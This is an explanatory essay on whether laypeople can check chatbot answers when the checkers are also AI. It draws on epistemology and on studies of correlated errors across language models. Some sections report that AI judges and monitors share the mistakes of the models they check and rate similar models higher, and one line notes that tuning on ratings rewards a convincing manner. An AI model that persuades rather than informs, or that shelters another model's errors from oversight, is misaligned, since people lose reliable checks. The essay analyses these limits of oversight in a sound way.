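# Can laypeople verify what an AI says when the checking tools are also AI?

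## What it means for a layperson to check an AI

Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions about medicine, law, the news and nearly anything else, and some of their answers are false. Most readers are laypeople on most subjects, meaning they lack the expertise to judge a claim directly from the evidence. A layperson who doubts an answer can turn to a checker, which is any tool or person that tests the claim and returns a verdict of true, false or uncertain. As of 2026, many of the most accessible checkers are also AI systems, so the layperson may doubt the verdict too.

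In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot about her heartburn tablets and reads that the regulator recalled them last month because of a contaminant. The answer includes a news photo of workers unloading crates of the tablets at an incinerator. To check, she asks another company's chatbot and gets the same answer. She then tries a search engine, where the summary at the top of the page also reports the recall and links to a health site. Finally, she uploads the photo to a detector, a classifier trained to estimate whether AI made an image, and the result is "3% likely AI". She throws the tablets away. The actual recall happened three years earlier and covered two batches from a different manufacturer. The health site had rewritten the old story without a date, and both chatbots and the search summary drew on that version. The photo is real but shows the old recall.

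All three of her checks used AI, but each tested something different. The second chatbot assessed whether the claim was true. The search summary, which a language model wrote from pages the search engine found, mainly indicated whether some source made the claim, and she could have confirmed that by opening the link. The detector estimated who or what made the picture. Its verdict was correct but irrelevant to the claim, since real and AI-made pictures can both accompany true or false stories. She felt she had three confirmations, but the second chatbot and the search summary relied on the same undated article as the original answer, and the detector assessed only the photograph. A shared error is a mistake that both an AI and its checker make, so that their agreement hides it. Checking the regulator's own list of recalls would have exposed this one in a minute or two.

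### How people say they check

Her routine is more thorough than what most people report. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. The sample matched the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity, region and income. An open-ended question about whether, why and how people check results from generative AI received 890 valid answers. Of these, 75% described checking at least sometimes (13% said "always"), and 24% said rarely or never. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources, commonly search engines and websites. Some opened the links that came with the answer or asked a human expert, and a few compared several AI tools.

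All of these answers are self-reports, and one researcher coded them. The 75% could easily be too high, since people can say they check without doing so. The 25% may be too low, because it leaves out anyone who cross-references but didn't think to write it down. Many respondents also seem to have assumed a clearer distinction between AI and non-AI checks than there is. Several said they check with a Google search, but Kelley and colleagues cite Pew Research Center data showing that a majority of US adults had already seen AI summaries in search results.

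Reasons for not checking were mostly about time and trust. Some people wrote that an extra step defeats the purpose of a tool they use to be quick, and one trusted the output because "it has access to the entire internet". Others wanted to check and did not know how. When the researchers showed people sample notices, reminders to verify the results went down well and bare warnings that AI makes mistakes did not, which makes sense if most people already know about the mistakes. (In the same survey 70% said that generative AI makes them at least sometimes.)

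Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious, absurd or at odds with what they already know. This habit takes little effort and catches obvious errors. But suppose a reader senses something off in three of every ten false answers and checks only those. Even a perfect checker will miss the other seven, because they look right to her and she never checks them. A layperson is likely to notice fewer false answers on the very questions where she needs help, because noticing that a dose or a legal deadline looks wrong takes some of the expertise she lacks. Kelley and colleagues give a similar warning, and add that people's inclination to check may change as mistakes become fewer or more subtle.

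### The novice/expert problem

The problem of judging an expert without being one is much older than chatbots. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one. In the 1980s the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson who relies on an expert necessarily does so blindly. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked a narrower question: when two supposed experts contradict each other, can a novice (his word for a layperson) who must decide before he could become an expert have good grounds for trusting one of them more? His answer is a qualified yes. The novice lacks the expert's reasons for the claim, but may have other reasons to think that this expert's reasons are good.

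Goldman lists five places to find them: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including credentials), evidence of interests and biases, and track records. The list assumes human experts, and some of the five apply to AI models better than others. Goldman's novice also knows from the experts' disagreement that something is wrong, while the woman with the tablets had no such warning.

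Arguments lose the most value as evidence when the expert is a chatbot. Goldman describes two ways an argument can help a novice. Sometimes the novice can judge the premises and see that they support the conclusion. More often the premises are "esoteric", meaning that only experts can tell whether they are true, and the novice has to judge how well each expert argues. If one expert rebuts every point and the other can't reply, that suggests the first knows more. Goldman also accepts quickness and smoothness as weak signs of expertise, but warns that skilled debaters can fake them. A chatbot can quickly and smoothly defend either side of nearly any question, so a layperson can infer very little from how well it argues. Developers also tune chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which directly rewards a convincing manner. A layperson can still judge an argument when she can check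 its premises herself. If the answer quotes a recall notice and links to it, she can read the notice instead of trusting the chatbot on the matter.

Laypeople can still use credentials to judge an AI, though in an altered form. Models pass professional exams, and outside testers publish their scores. But a medical licence is evidence of a set of abilities that tend to occur together in people who have been through medical school, and whether the same exam score is evidence of the same abilities in a model is a separate empirical question. Laypeople can also still use evidence of bias, though less directly, because the interests involved are the developer's. To show how strong such effects can be among humans, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company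 sponsors. He thought that a bias shared by a whole field is the hardest for a novice to spot, because every further opinion has the same bias. Chatbots that learned from much the same text are a plausible example.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, and they also carry over best to AI. They work because a claim that only experts can judge now may later be one that anyone can check. Only an expert can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. A layperson can score a model's past answers in the same way wherever outcomes become visible. But the record belongs to a particular version of a model, and developers replace versions every few months.

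### Bayes' rule, base rates and independence

That leaves agreement, which is what people rely on when they ask a second chatbot. Saying what it is worth takes a little probability. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a claim that is 80% likely to be true has odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting a piece of evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of getting it if the claim is false.

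Suppose that one in five of a chatbot's answers about drug recalls is false before any check (the base rate), and that a checker marks 90% of true answers and 30% of false ones as true. These numbers are made up. If the checker marks an answer as true, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3. The odds that the answer is true go from 4:1 to 12:1, so the probability rises from 80% to about 92%.

Now suppose the verdict is "false". This checker rejects 70% of false claims and 10% of true ones, so a rejection multiplies the odds that the answer is false by 7. If one answer in five is false, those odds rise from 1:4 to 7:4, and the rejected answer has about a 64% chance of being false. If only one in fifty is false, they rise from 1:49 to 1:7, and the rejected answer is still true seven times out of eight. How far to believe a rejection therefore depends on how common false answers are as well as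 on the checker's accuracy. This partly supports the habit of checking on suspicion, since answers that look odd are presumably false more often than the rest, and a rejection of one of them deserves more belief.

The 30% has to be the rate at which the checker endorses false claims *that the first chatbot has produced*, which may differ greatly from its rate on false claims in general. A check is independent if its chance of failing does not rise when the thing it checks has failed. If the two systems tend to get the same questions wrong, the checker might endorse 80% of the first one's errors. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and the second opinion raises the chance that the claim is true from 80% to about 82%.

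Goldman works out the same point for human experts. Let H be the claim, and X and Y two people who both believe it. The likelihood ratio for their joint testimony is

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

where X and Y stand for the two people's belief in H. The left-hand fraction is what X's word is worth alone, and the right-hand fraction is what Y adds. If Y is a guru's slavish follower, Y believes whatever X believes whether or not it is true, so the right-hand fraction is 1/1 and Y adds nothing. Nor does it help if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as it is 80% for truths and falsehoods alike. A thousand such followers are worth no more than one guru. Y adds something only when Y is more likely to go along with X's true beliefs than with X's false ones.

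A high rate of agreement between two chatbots is not in itself evidence of dependence, because two good sources will often agree because both are right. Researchers can test for dependence by measuring how often the second chatbot agrees with the first when the first is wrong, but a layperson with a single question can't. Goldman describes two ways Y can pass the test. Y may have reached the belief without going through X, as a separate eyewitness does, or Y may have started from X's reasons, looked hard for flaws, and found none that hold up. A search summary that retrieves the same health site as the chatbot meets neither condition.

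Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Someone who chose a guru carefully from many does give an outsider some evidence about the guru by following. But if the outsider does not yet know how good the guru is, such a follower meets the inequality above, because a guru who is right is more likely to be one whom careful people pick. The objection therefore affects how many followers pass the test but does not refute the test itself. A chatbot that repeats a web page because the page ranked first in a search has made no such careful choice, so it does not pass the test in this way.

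### Circles, regresses and copies of the same newspaper

Asking a chatbot whether its own answer was right also invites the complaint that the procedure is circular. Alston (1986) made this complaint precise in *Epistemic Circularity*. Suppose someone tries to show that sense perception is reliable by listing many perceptual beliefs and noting that most were true. If one of those beliefs is that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, somebody has to check it by looking, whether out the window or at a photograph. The argument is not circular in the logician's sense, because the conclusion that perception is reliable is not among its premises. But nobody who seriously doubted perception could accept those premises.

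A layperson could easily ask a chatbot twenty questions, have it mark its own answers, and count how many it marks correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes a similar case from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. Without ever looking in her car's gas tank, Roxanne reads the gauge, believes that the tank holds what the gauge shows, notes each time that the two match, and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

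Alston himself thought that even a circular argument for the reliability of perception can justify its conclusion, provided that perception is in fact reliable and people are entitled to perceptual beliefs without first proving that it is. But such an argument can't rationally persuade someone who thoroughly doubts the conclusion. He later conceded that a crystal-ball gazer could likewise argue that if gazing is reliable, its record, as read off the crystal ball, will show it. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* contends that accepting such arguments has worse consequences than Alston thought. His view is of little use for checking an AI anyway, since the person checking is usually the one who doubts it.

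But Alston's problem is worst for what he calls basic sources, whose reliability nobody can argue for cogently without using premises from the source itself. Perception is plausibly a basic source, but a chatbot is not, because its user can read the packaging, phone a pharmacist or open the regulator's list without going through the chatbot. People check AI with AI because it is convenient, and they can use these other sources instead.

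A man in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* buys several copies of the same newspaper to make sure that what it prints is true. Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* presents the passage as depending on the idea that justification means appealing to something independent. The second copy matches the first whether the story is true or false, so its likelihood ratio under Bayes' rule is 1. Asking one chatbot the same question twice is slightly more informative. Its answers can vary from run to run, and a changed answer shows that at least one was wrong, though a repeated answer shows much less. A rival company's chatbot is like a different newspaper, which may or may not have taken its story from the same agency report.

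"It's just AI checking AI" can therefore mean several things. It can mean circularity, as when a chatbot checks its own work. It can mean a regress, in which every checker needs a checker. For example, a detector is used to check a photo, a published test is used to check the detector, and someone may then ask why the test should be trusted. Since nobody has endless sources, a regress must either stop somewhere or become circular. For a layperson, it can stop at something she can see for herself or at someone she already has grounds to trust. The phrase can also mean dependence, where two systems learned from overlapping text or read the same page, but neither is the reason to trust the other. This is what went wrong with the tablets. Dependence comes in degrees, usually measured by the error correlation, which is 0 when there is no linear link between two systems' mistakes and 1 when the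 mistakes always fall on the same questions.

### The thermometer reply

The best answer to these worries comes from the history of thermometers. As the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), early experimenters had no trustworthy thermometer to test the others against, but they still developed good ones. We infer temperature from something visible in a thermometer, such as the height of a column of liquid, using a law that connects the two. Testing that law would require already knowing the temperature. This was a practical problem, because thermometers that agreed at 0 and 100 degrees could disagree in between. In figures reproduced in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture slides, when a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one 26.

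In the 1840s, the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without first knowing the true temperature. He reasoned that a type of thermometer could be accurate only if thermometers of that type agreed with one another when he varied how he built them. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When the air thermometer read 350 degrees, mercury in one kind of glass read 360.5 and in another 354. Air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other, according to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Chang uses the term epistemic iteration for the longer process in which people start from the standards they have and use them to correct those same standards. NYU's slides include his example of scratched glasses, through which he could still see the scratches. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia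 of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Chang and Bas van Fraassen conclude that the circularity of using standards to correct themselves is not vicious.

People can, to some extent, compare chatbots, search summaries and detectors with one another as Regnault compared thermometers, but the method requires instruments that can go wrong independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who uses a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when they get hotter. The test is suspect because mercury thermometers themselves work by expansion. Calibrating the thermometer against a gas thermometer whose working does not presuppose that law solves the problem, though a second mercury thermometer would not help. Regnault also knew how his instruments differed, while a person with two chatbots usually doesn't know this about them.

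Consistency was also only a minimum requirement. Regnault showed that air thermometers performed better than their rivals, but not that they were correct. The NYU slides raise the possibility that two types of thermometer could each be self-consistent yet disagree with each other, in which case the test could not decide between them. The test also relies on the assumption that a body has only one temperature at a time, whereas a question like "Is this supplement safe?" has no single answer until someone specifies the dose and the person taking it.

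The mercury, alcohol and water thermometers agreed at both ends of the scale because their makers had set them to, but they differed by up to 24 degrees in the middle. Similarly, a layperson who tests two chatbots on questions she can already answer is checking them only at the ends of the scale, and their agreement there may not carry over to a question she is unsure about. To know how far to trust their agreement on that question, she needs somebody to have measured how often the two are both wrong at once on questions of that kind.

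## How much a second AI's agreement is worth

Once someone has measured how often two systems are wrong together, a layperson can use a short formula to work out how much their agreement is worth. The same formula can be used to compare choosing a second chatbot that is more accurate than the first with choosing one that fails on different questions.

### The chance that both are wrong

Take yes/no questions, where two wrong answers are always the same answer. Let $p_1$ be the share of questions that the first system gets wrong and $p_2$ the share that the second gets wrong. Score each system 1 on a question it gets wrong and 0 on one it gets right. The first system's scores then have an average of $p_1$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$, and the product of the two systems' scores is 1 only where both are wrong. The error correlation ρ is the average of that product, minus $p_1p_2$,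 divided by both standard deviations. Rearranging gives

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that two unrelated systems would have by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies the formula only to false claims, so its $p$ is the share of false claims that a model accepts. The algebra is the same for all kinds of errors.

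Two systems with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong, so the rate of shared errors is at most the smaller of $p_1$ and $p_2$. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong on 0.5% of questions if their errors are independent, and on at most 5% however correlated their errors are. A checker with half the first system's error rate therefore exposes at least half of the first system's errors.

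Now suppose that both systems are wrong 10% of the time.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.26 | ρ = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are wrong | 1% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| The two disagree | 18% | 13% | 12% |
| An agreed answer is wrong | 1.2% | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| Share of the first system's errors that the second exposes | 90% | 67% | 58% |

In the last column, both systems are wrong on 4.2% of questions (0.01 + 0.36 × 0.09 = 0.0424). Both are right on 84.2%, so they agree on 88.5%, and 4.8% of the answers they agree on are wrong (4.2 / 88.5). By Bayes' rule, the second system's agreement multiplies the odds that the first answer is right by 9 if the two are independent, but only by 2.8 at a correlation of 0.26 and by 2.2 at 0.36.

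These values of ρ are illustrative. Gorbett and colleagues measured 0.26 and 0.36, but for classifiers that read the internal activations of AI models. That is a very different setting from two chatbots answering a question about heartburn tablets.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two systems that are each right 90% of the time give opposite answers to a yes/no question, each is equally likely to be wrong, so the chance that the first answer is false rises from 10% to 50%. Chatbots do sometimes disagree, as Grok and Perplexity do about posts on X, and a layperson who sees this learns that she needs another kind of check. She will see disagreement less often if the systems tend to make the same errors.

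### When agreement is worth nothing

Goldman calls the guru's slavish follower a "non-discriminating reflector", and the formula can represent such a follower. Suppose the first system is wrong on 10% of questions. The second gives the same answer as the first on 80% of questions, regardless of whether that answer is right, and the opposite answer on the rest. The second system is then wrong on 26% of questions, and both are wrong on 8%. Since they agree on 80% of questions, an agreed answer is wrong 10% of the time, as often as the first system's answer alone.

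The error correlation in this case is only 0.41. Two systems with that correlation that are each wrong 10% of the time would be wrong on about 5% of the answers they agree on, about half the rate for either system alone. So judging what a second opinion is worth requires knowing the checker's own accuracy as well as the correlation.

The philosophers David Coady and Jennifer Lackey replied to Goldman that partly dependent opinions still count, because someone who takes a belief from another person may have been ready to reject it had it looked wrong. In the table, agreement at a correlation of 0.36 halves the risk of error, which supports their reply. It also supports Goldman, since such opinions pass his test. How close real AI models come to being reflectors of one another remains an empirical question.

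### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how often models give the same wrong answer. It used stored answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71, and compared pairs of models only on questions that both got wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would agree 33% of the time. The models agreed about 60% of the time. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong,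 although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

However, two students who never met would also choose the same wrong option more often than the 33% expected from random guessing, because some wrong options tempt anyone who half knows the subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark from October, has an extreme case, in which the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Whether this comes from similarities between the models or from a tempting wrong option hardly matters to a layperson, because she sees two chatbots agreeing either way.

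If two systems that both get an open question wrong sometimes give different wrong answers, the yes/no table overstates the chance that an agreed answer is wrong. Suppose both systems are wrong on the same 4.2% of questions and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. An agreed answer is then wrong 2.9% of the time instead of 4.8%, because the systems disagree in the other 40%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes/no questions already agree on 82% of them, since both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. The measure is

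$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. If the two models agreed on 91% of questions, they would score (91 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.5. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a near-tie counts for less than a confident choice.

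Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key, which is roughly what a layperson asks of a second chatbot. All nine judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers as correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% for the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B. This can happen without favouritism, because a judge that would have made the same mistake will tend to mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges also marked down models more accurate than themselves, because they failed to recognise right answers to questions they got wrong.

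All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, apart from those in the Colombian benchmark. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested more recent ones in September and October 2026. It used the vendors' fast, cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to grade essays, dialogues, exam answers and chatbot replies against written criteria, about 5,000 judgments in all. It compared them with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Despite the different design, when Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. This overlap is very large, though some of it may reflect a shared marking standard,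 because "wrong" here means at odds with human raters, and the models were harsher than the raters on most of the graded scales.

### Does another company's model help?

A natural way to check a chatbot's answer is to ask a chatbot from a different company. In November 2026, Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps, using 15 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) from five families. The models judged fixed claims, such as statements comparing two numbers. Gorbett and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's activations whether a claim is true.

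With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted (the shared error) fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared error rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%, partly because two families contributed only one model each, and those models were less accurate. About half of the shared error in the formula came from $p_1p_2$, which changing families does not affect. A drop of 0.1 in the correlation reduced shared error by about one percentage point, as in the table above. Shared error for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models matters far more than whether they share a maker.

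The family comparison used probes rather than the models' written answers. Written answers had about the same correlation (0.25, against 0.28 for the first type of probe), but two models accepted the same false claim more often (13.3% of the time, against 9.1%) because the written answers were less accurate. This suggests that a layperson should look for accuracy first. If both systems in the table had error rates of 5% instead of 10%, with the correlation still at 0.36, shared errors would fall from 4.2% to 2.0%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 and leaving the error rates at 10% would reduce shared errors only to 3.3%.

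Studies of written answers also find small family effects. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of fairly easy benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.53 within a provider's family and 0.46 across families. On a harder one, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), in which 15 models made rough numerical estimates, found no distinguishable difference between same-family pairs and other pairs. In Kim and colleagues' regressions, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by two percentage points on one leaderboard and nearly seven on the other.

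How differently two models write may predict whether they make the same mistakes better than their brands do. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected responses to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and ran them through a file compressor, because texts with many patterns in common take up less space when compressed together than separately. After correcting for length and for how often each character occurs, they found that pairs of models with fewer common patterns also chose the same wrong answer less often on ten separate benchmarks. The association was modest (about −0.22, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation), and differences in the responses' meaning did not improve the prediction. Panels of five models chosen for this kind of diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote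 than equally capable panels. A developer could use this method to choose a checker, but compressing thousands of responses is impractical for a layperson with a question to check.

### Asking a third, a fourth and a ninth

A person with several apps on her phone can also take a vote. Survey statisticians have long had a formula for how many independent opinions a correlated group is worth. If $n$ voters are equally noisy and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is $1 + (n-1)\rho$ times what it would be for $n$ independent voters. The group is therefore as steady as a smaller independent one with

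$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

members. Two chatbots with a correlation of 0.36 are worth about 1.5 votes. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and stops, so at that correlation no number of chatbots is worth more than 2.8.

Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (May 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label counted as correct. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates reached about 94%. On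 two similar datasets, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. The three most correlated pairs of models each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

The judges were still more reliable when they all agreed. All nine agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with 37% of the pairs on which any judge dissented. But nine independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous cases. Part of this gap exists because Kohli deliberately included sentences that people label differently. On pairs where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, the panel was worth 2.7 votes, which is more than on the full set but still far fewer than nine.

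*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), published by Amazon in July 2026, reports a more favourable result. Seven models, each with three different prompts, checked whether a product's description supported a stated attribute such as its colour. These 21 judges had an error correlation of 0.36, which made them worth about 2.6 independent votes by Kohli's formula. Yet no single judge outperformed the majority, which matched the final labels 95% of the time. An expert reviewed 100 of the unanimous verdicts that matched the product data's original label and found none that needed correcting.

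The two results are compatible, because effective votes measure how much noise averaging removes, not whether a majority beats its best member. If one judge is far better than the others, they outvote it when it is right, but if the judges are of similar quality, even 2.6 effective votes can beat a single judge. Most of the product questions also had a definite answer in the text. But the comparison favoured the panel, because Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original label without human review whenever the majority matched it. This happened in 89% of cases, and a lone judge who dissented in one of them was automatically counted as wrong. Zero corrections in 100 cases is also consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

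In the Colombian law benchmark, the majority answer of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but someone without the answer key could not have told which models were right.

Pairwise correlations also become a less reliable guide to shared errors as the number of models grows. Chen proves that with three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often *all* of them are wrong. Suppose, for example, that every chatbot gets the same 3% of questions wrong, and that each errs independently on about 7% of the rest. Each chatbot is then wrong on about 10% of questions, and every pair has a correlation of 0.28, which looks harmless. Two chatbots are both wrong on 3.5% of questions. Adding a third lowers the share that all of them get wrong to just over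 3%, and more chatbots make practically no difference because they all fail on the same 3%.

Chen found such a core of hard questions in a pool of 67 models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, more than twice what a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The form of the question also mattered. On 79 graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least one model answered every question correctly. When Chen removed the options and asked for a written answer, all the models failed ten of the questions, though a panel of language models did the grading, so this figure also relies on AI judgment. The written format is closer to how laypeople use chatbots, since they rarely supply four options. But models that all fail an open question may give different wrong answers, in which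 case the reader can at least see that they disagree.

### Asking the same model again

Many people will check a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot again. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* shows that averaging a model's repeated estimates of a quantity removes only part of the error. The estimates scattered independently around the model's own average for the question, and averaging removes that scatter. But the average itself was off, and asking the same model again doesn't correct it. Other models tended to be off in the same direction, with a correlation of roughly 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases.

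*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, July 2026) examines whether an answer an AI gives repeatedly is likely to be correct. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course put hard science and mathematics questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 times each. On about three-quarters of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples, and 48% of those steady answers were wrong. Its most common answer was wrong on 52% of all the science questions, so consistency was almost useless as a sign of correctness. Consistency was more useful in a smaller test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with ten samples per question, where steady answers were wrong 20% of the time, against 37% overall. For the larger Claude Opus 4.7, the error rate was 36% for steady answers and 42% overall.

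Agreement from a different model is worth more, though not by as much as one would hope. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the science questions, and it agreed with each of them on 22 to 29. It shared ten wrong answers with Claude Haiku 4.5 and ten with Sonnet 4.6, so at least a third of the answers each pair agreed on were wrong. That is better than 48%, but the samples are tiny and these questions are much harder than most of what people ask.

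In Chen's cleaner comparison, the error correlation was 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. At those correlations, two answers from the same model are worth 1.1 independent answers, and two from different models are worth 1.4. Combining three different models beat combining three answers from the best one by 2.7 percentage points on average. In the Amazon study, three model families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, while one family with three prompts was right 89.9% of the time.

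*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, July 2026) helps explain this. If a model lacks a piece of knowledge, it should fail all the questions that need it, so its answers to those questions should be right or wrong together. Ali looked for such groups of questions in 12 sets of repeated answers, each from a single model, and found none when every answer had its own random seed. That makes sense because a model's knowledge is the same on every run, and asking again only resamples its guesses. A gap in that knowledge can show up only in comparison with a model that doesn't have the same gap. In an analysis that Ali chose after seeing the data, two larger models flagged Qwen2.5-7B's errors better than 100 of its own repeated answers did.

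### Why models share errors

Shared training data is the usual suspected cause of shared errors. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a popular misconception or a badly outdated article can reach all of them. None of these studies tests this directly, since companies rarely publish what they train on. Kim and colleagues could, however, test the effect of common ancestry. Models with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers nearly eight percentage points more often than other pairs. One of the closest pairs, at 97%, was a Llama language model and a version of it that also reads images. A layperson can unknowingly check a model's answer against the same model, because two apps with different names may both use it.

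When a benchmark's answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer are both marked wrong in the same way, which looks like shared error. Suppose 2% of the keys are wrong, and two models whose errors are otherwise independent are each marked wrong on 10% of the questions. The bad keys alone produce a correlation of 0.18 between their errors. If the models improve until each is marked wrong on only 3% of the questions, the same bad keys produce a correlation of 0.66, although the models have become no more alike. This could explain some of the reported rise in shared error among more accurate models.

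Bad labels are unlikely to explain all of the error that models share. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of the answer key as doubtful, and removing those items changed the models' average shared error by about 5%. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between written answers on a curated set of simple statements with almost no labelling mistakes, and 0.24 on the set with the most. If bad labels were the main cause, the correlation should have been higher on the set with more mistakes. Ding's data do contain suspicious cases, such as a question where the listed answer is B but all four models answered D.

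The multiple-choice format adds some shared error. Ali tested 24 models on 500 questions and found that questions tended to go right or wrong together when their correct options had the same letter. This was the largest pattern apart from general ability. When Ali reordered the options, the pattern followed the letter, not the question. One very small model, which answered "A" 81% of the time, accounted for much of it. These errors would disappear in an ordinary conversation, which has no lettered options, so benchmark correlations may be somewhat too high for a layperson's purposes. However, there were science questions that every model got wrong only after Chen removed the options, which suggests that the format can also hide shared error.

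### Asking for the opposite

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test for shared error that needs no answer key. The tester asks a model separately about a claim and its opposite, exactly one of which is true. In one of their pairs, the claims are that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a reader can see that without knowing which number is bigger. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, because each has accepted the false one.

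A layperson can do this with two fresh conversations. In one she asks whether it is true that the regulator recalled the tablets last month, and in the other whether it is true that the regulator did *not* recall them. Two yeses mean the chatbot is agreeing with however she phrases the question, and she should check another source. The claims have to be real opposites. "This drug is safe in pregnancy" and "this drug is known to be harmful in pregnancy" can both be false if nobody has studied it.

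The test misses any error in which a model's two answers are consistent with each other. A model may accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. Someone who doesn't know which claim is true can't tell a flip from a correct pair of answers. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in ten. If both also accept the true claim in six of those ten, the test catches six shared errors and misses four. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no amount of unlabelled data can reveal the missed errors without some assumption about which claims are true.

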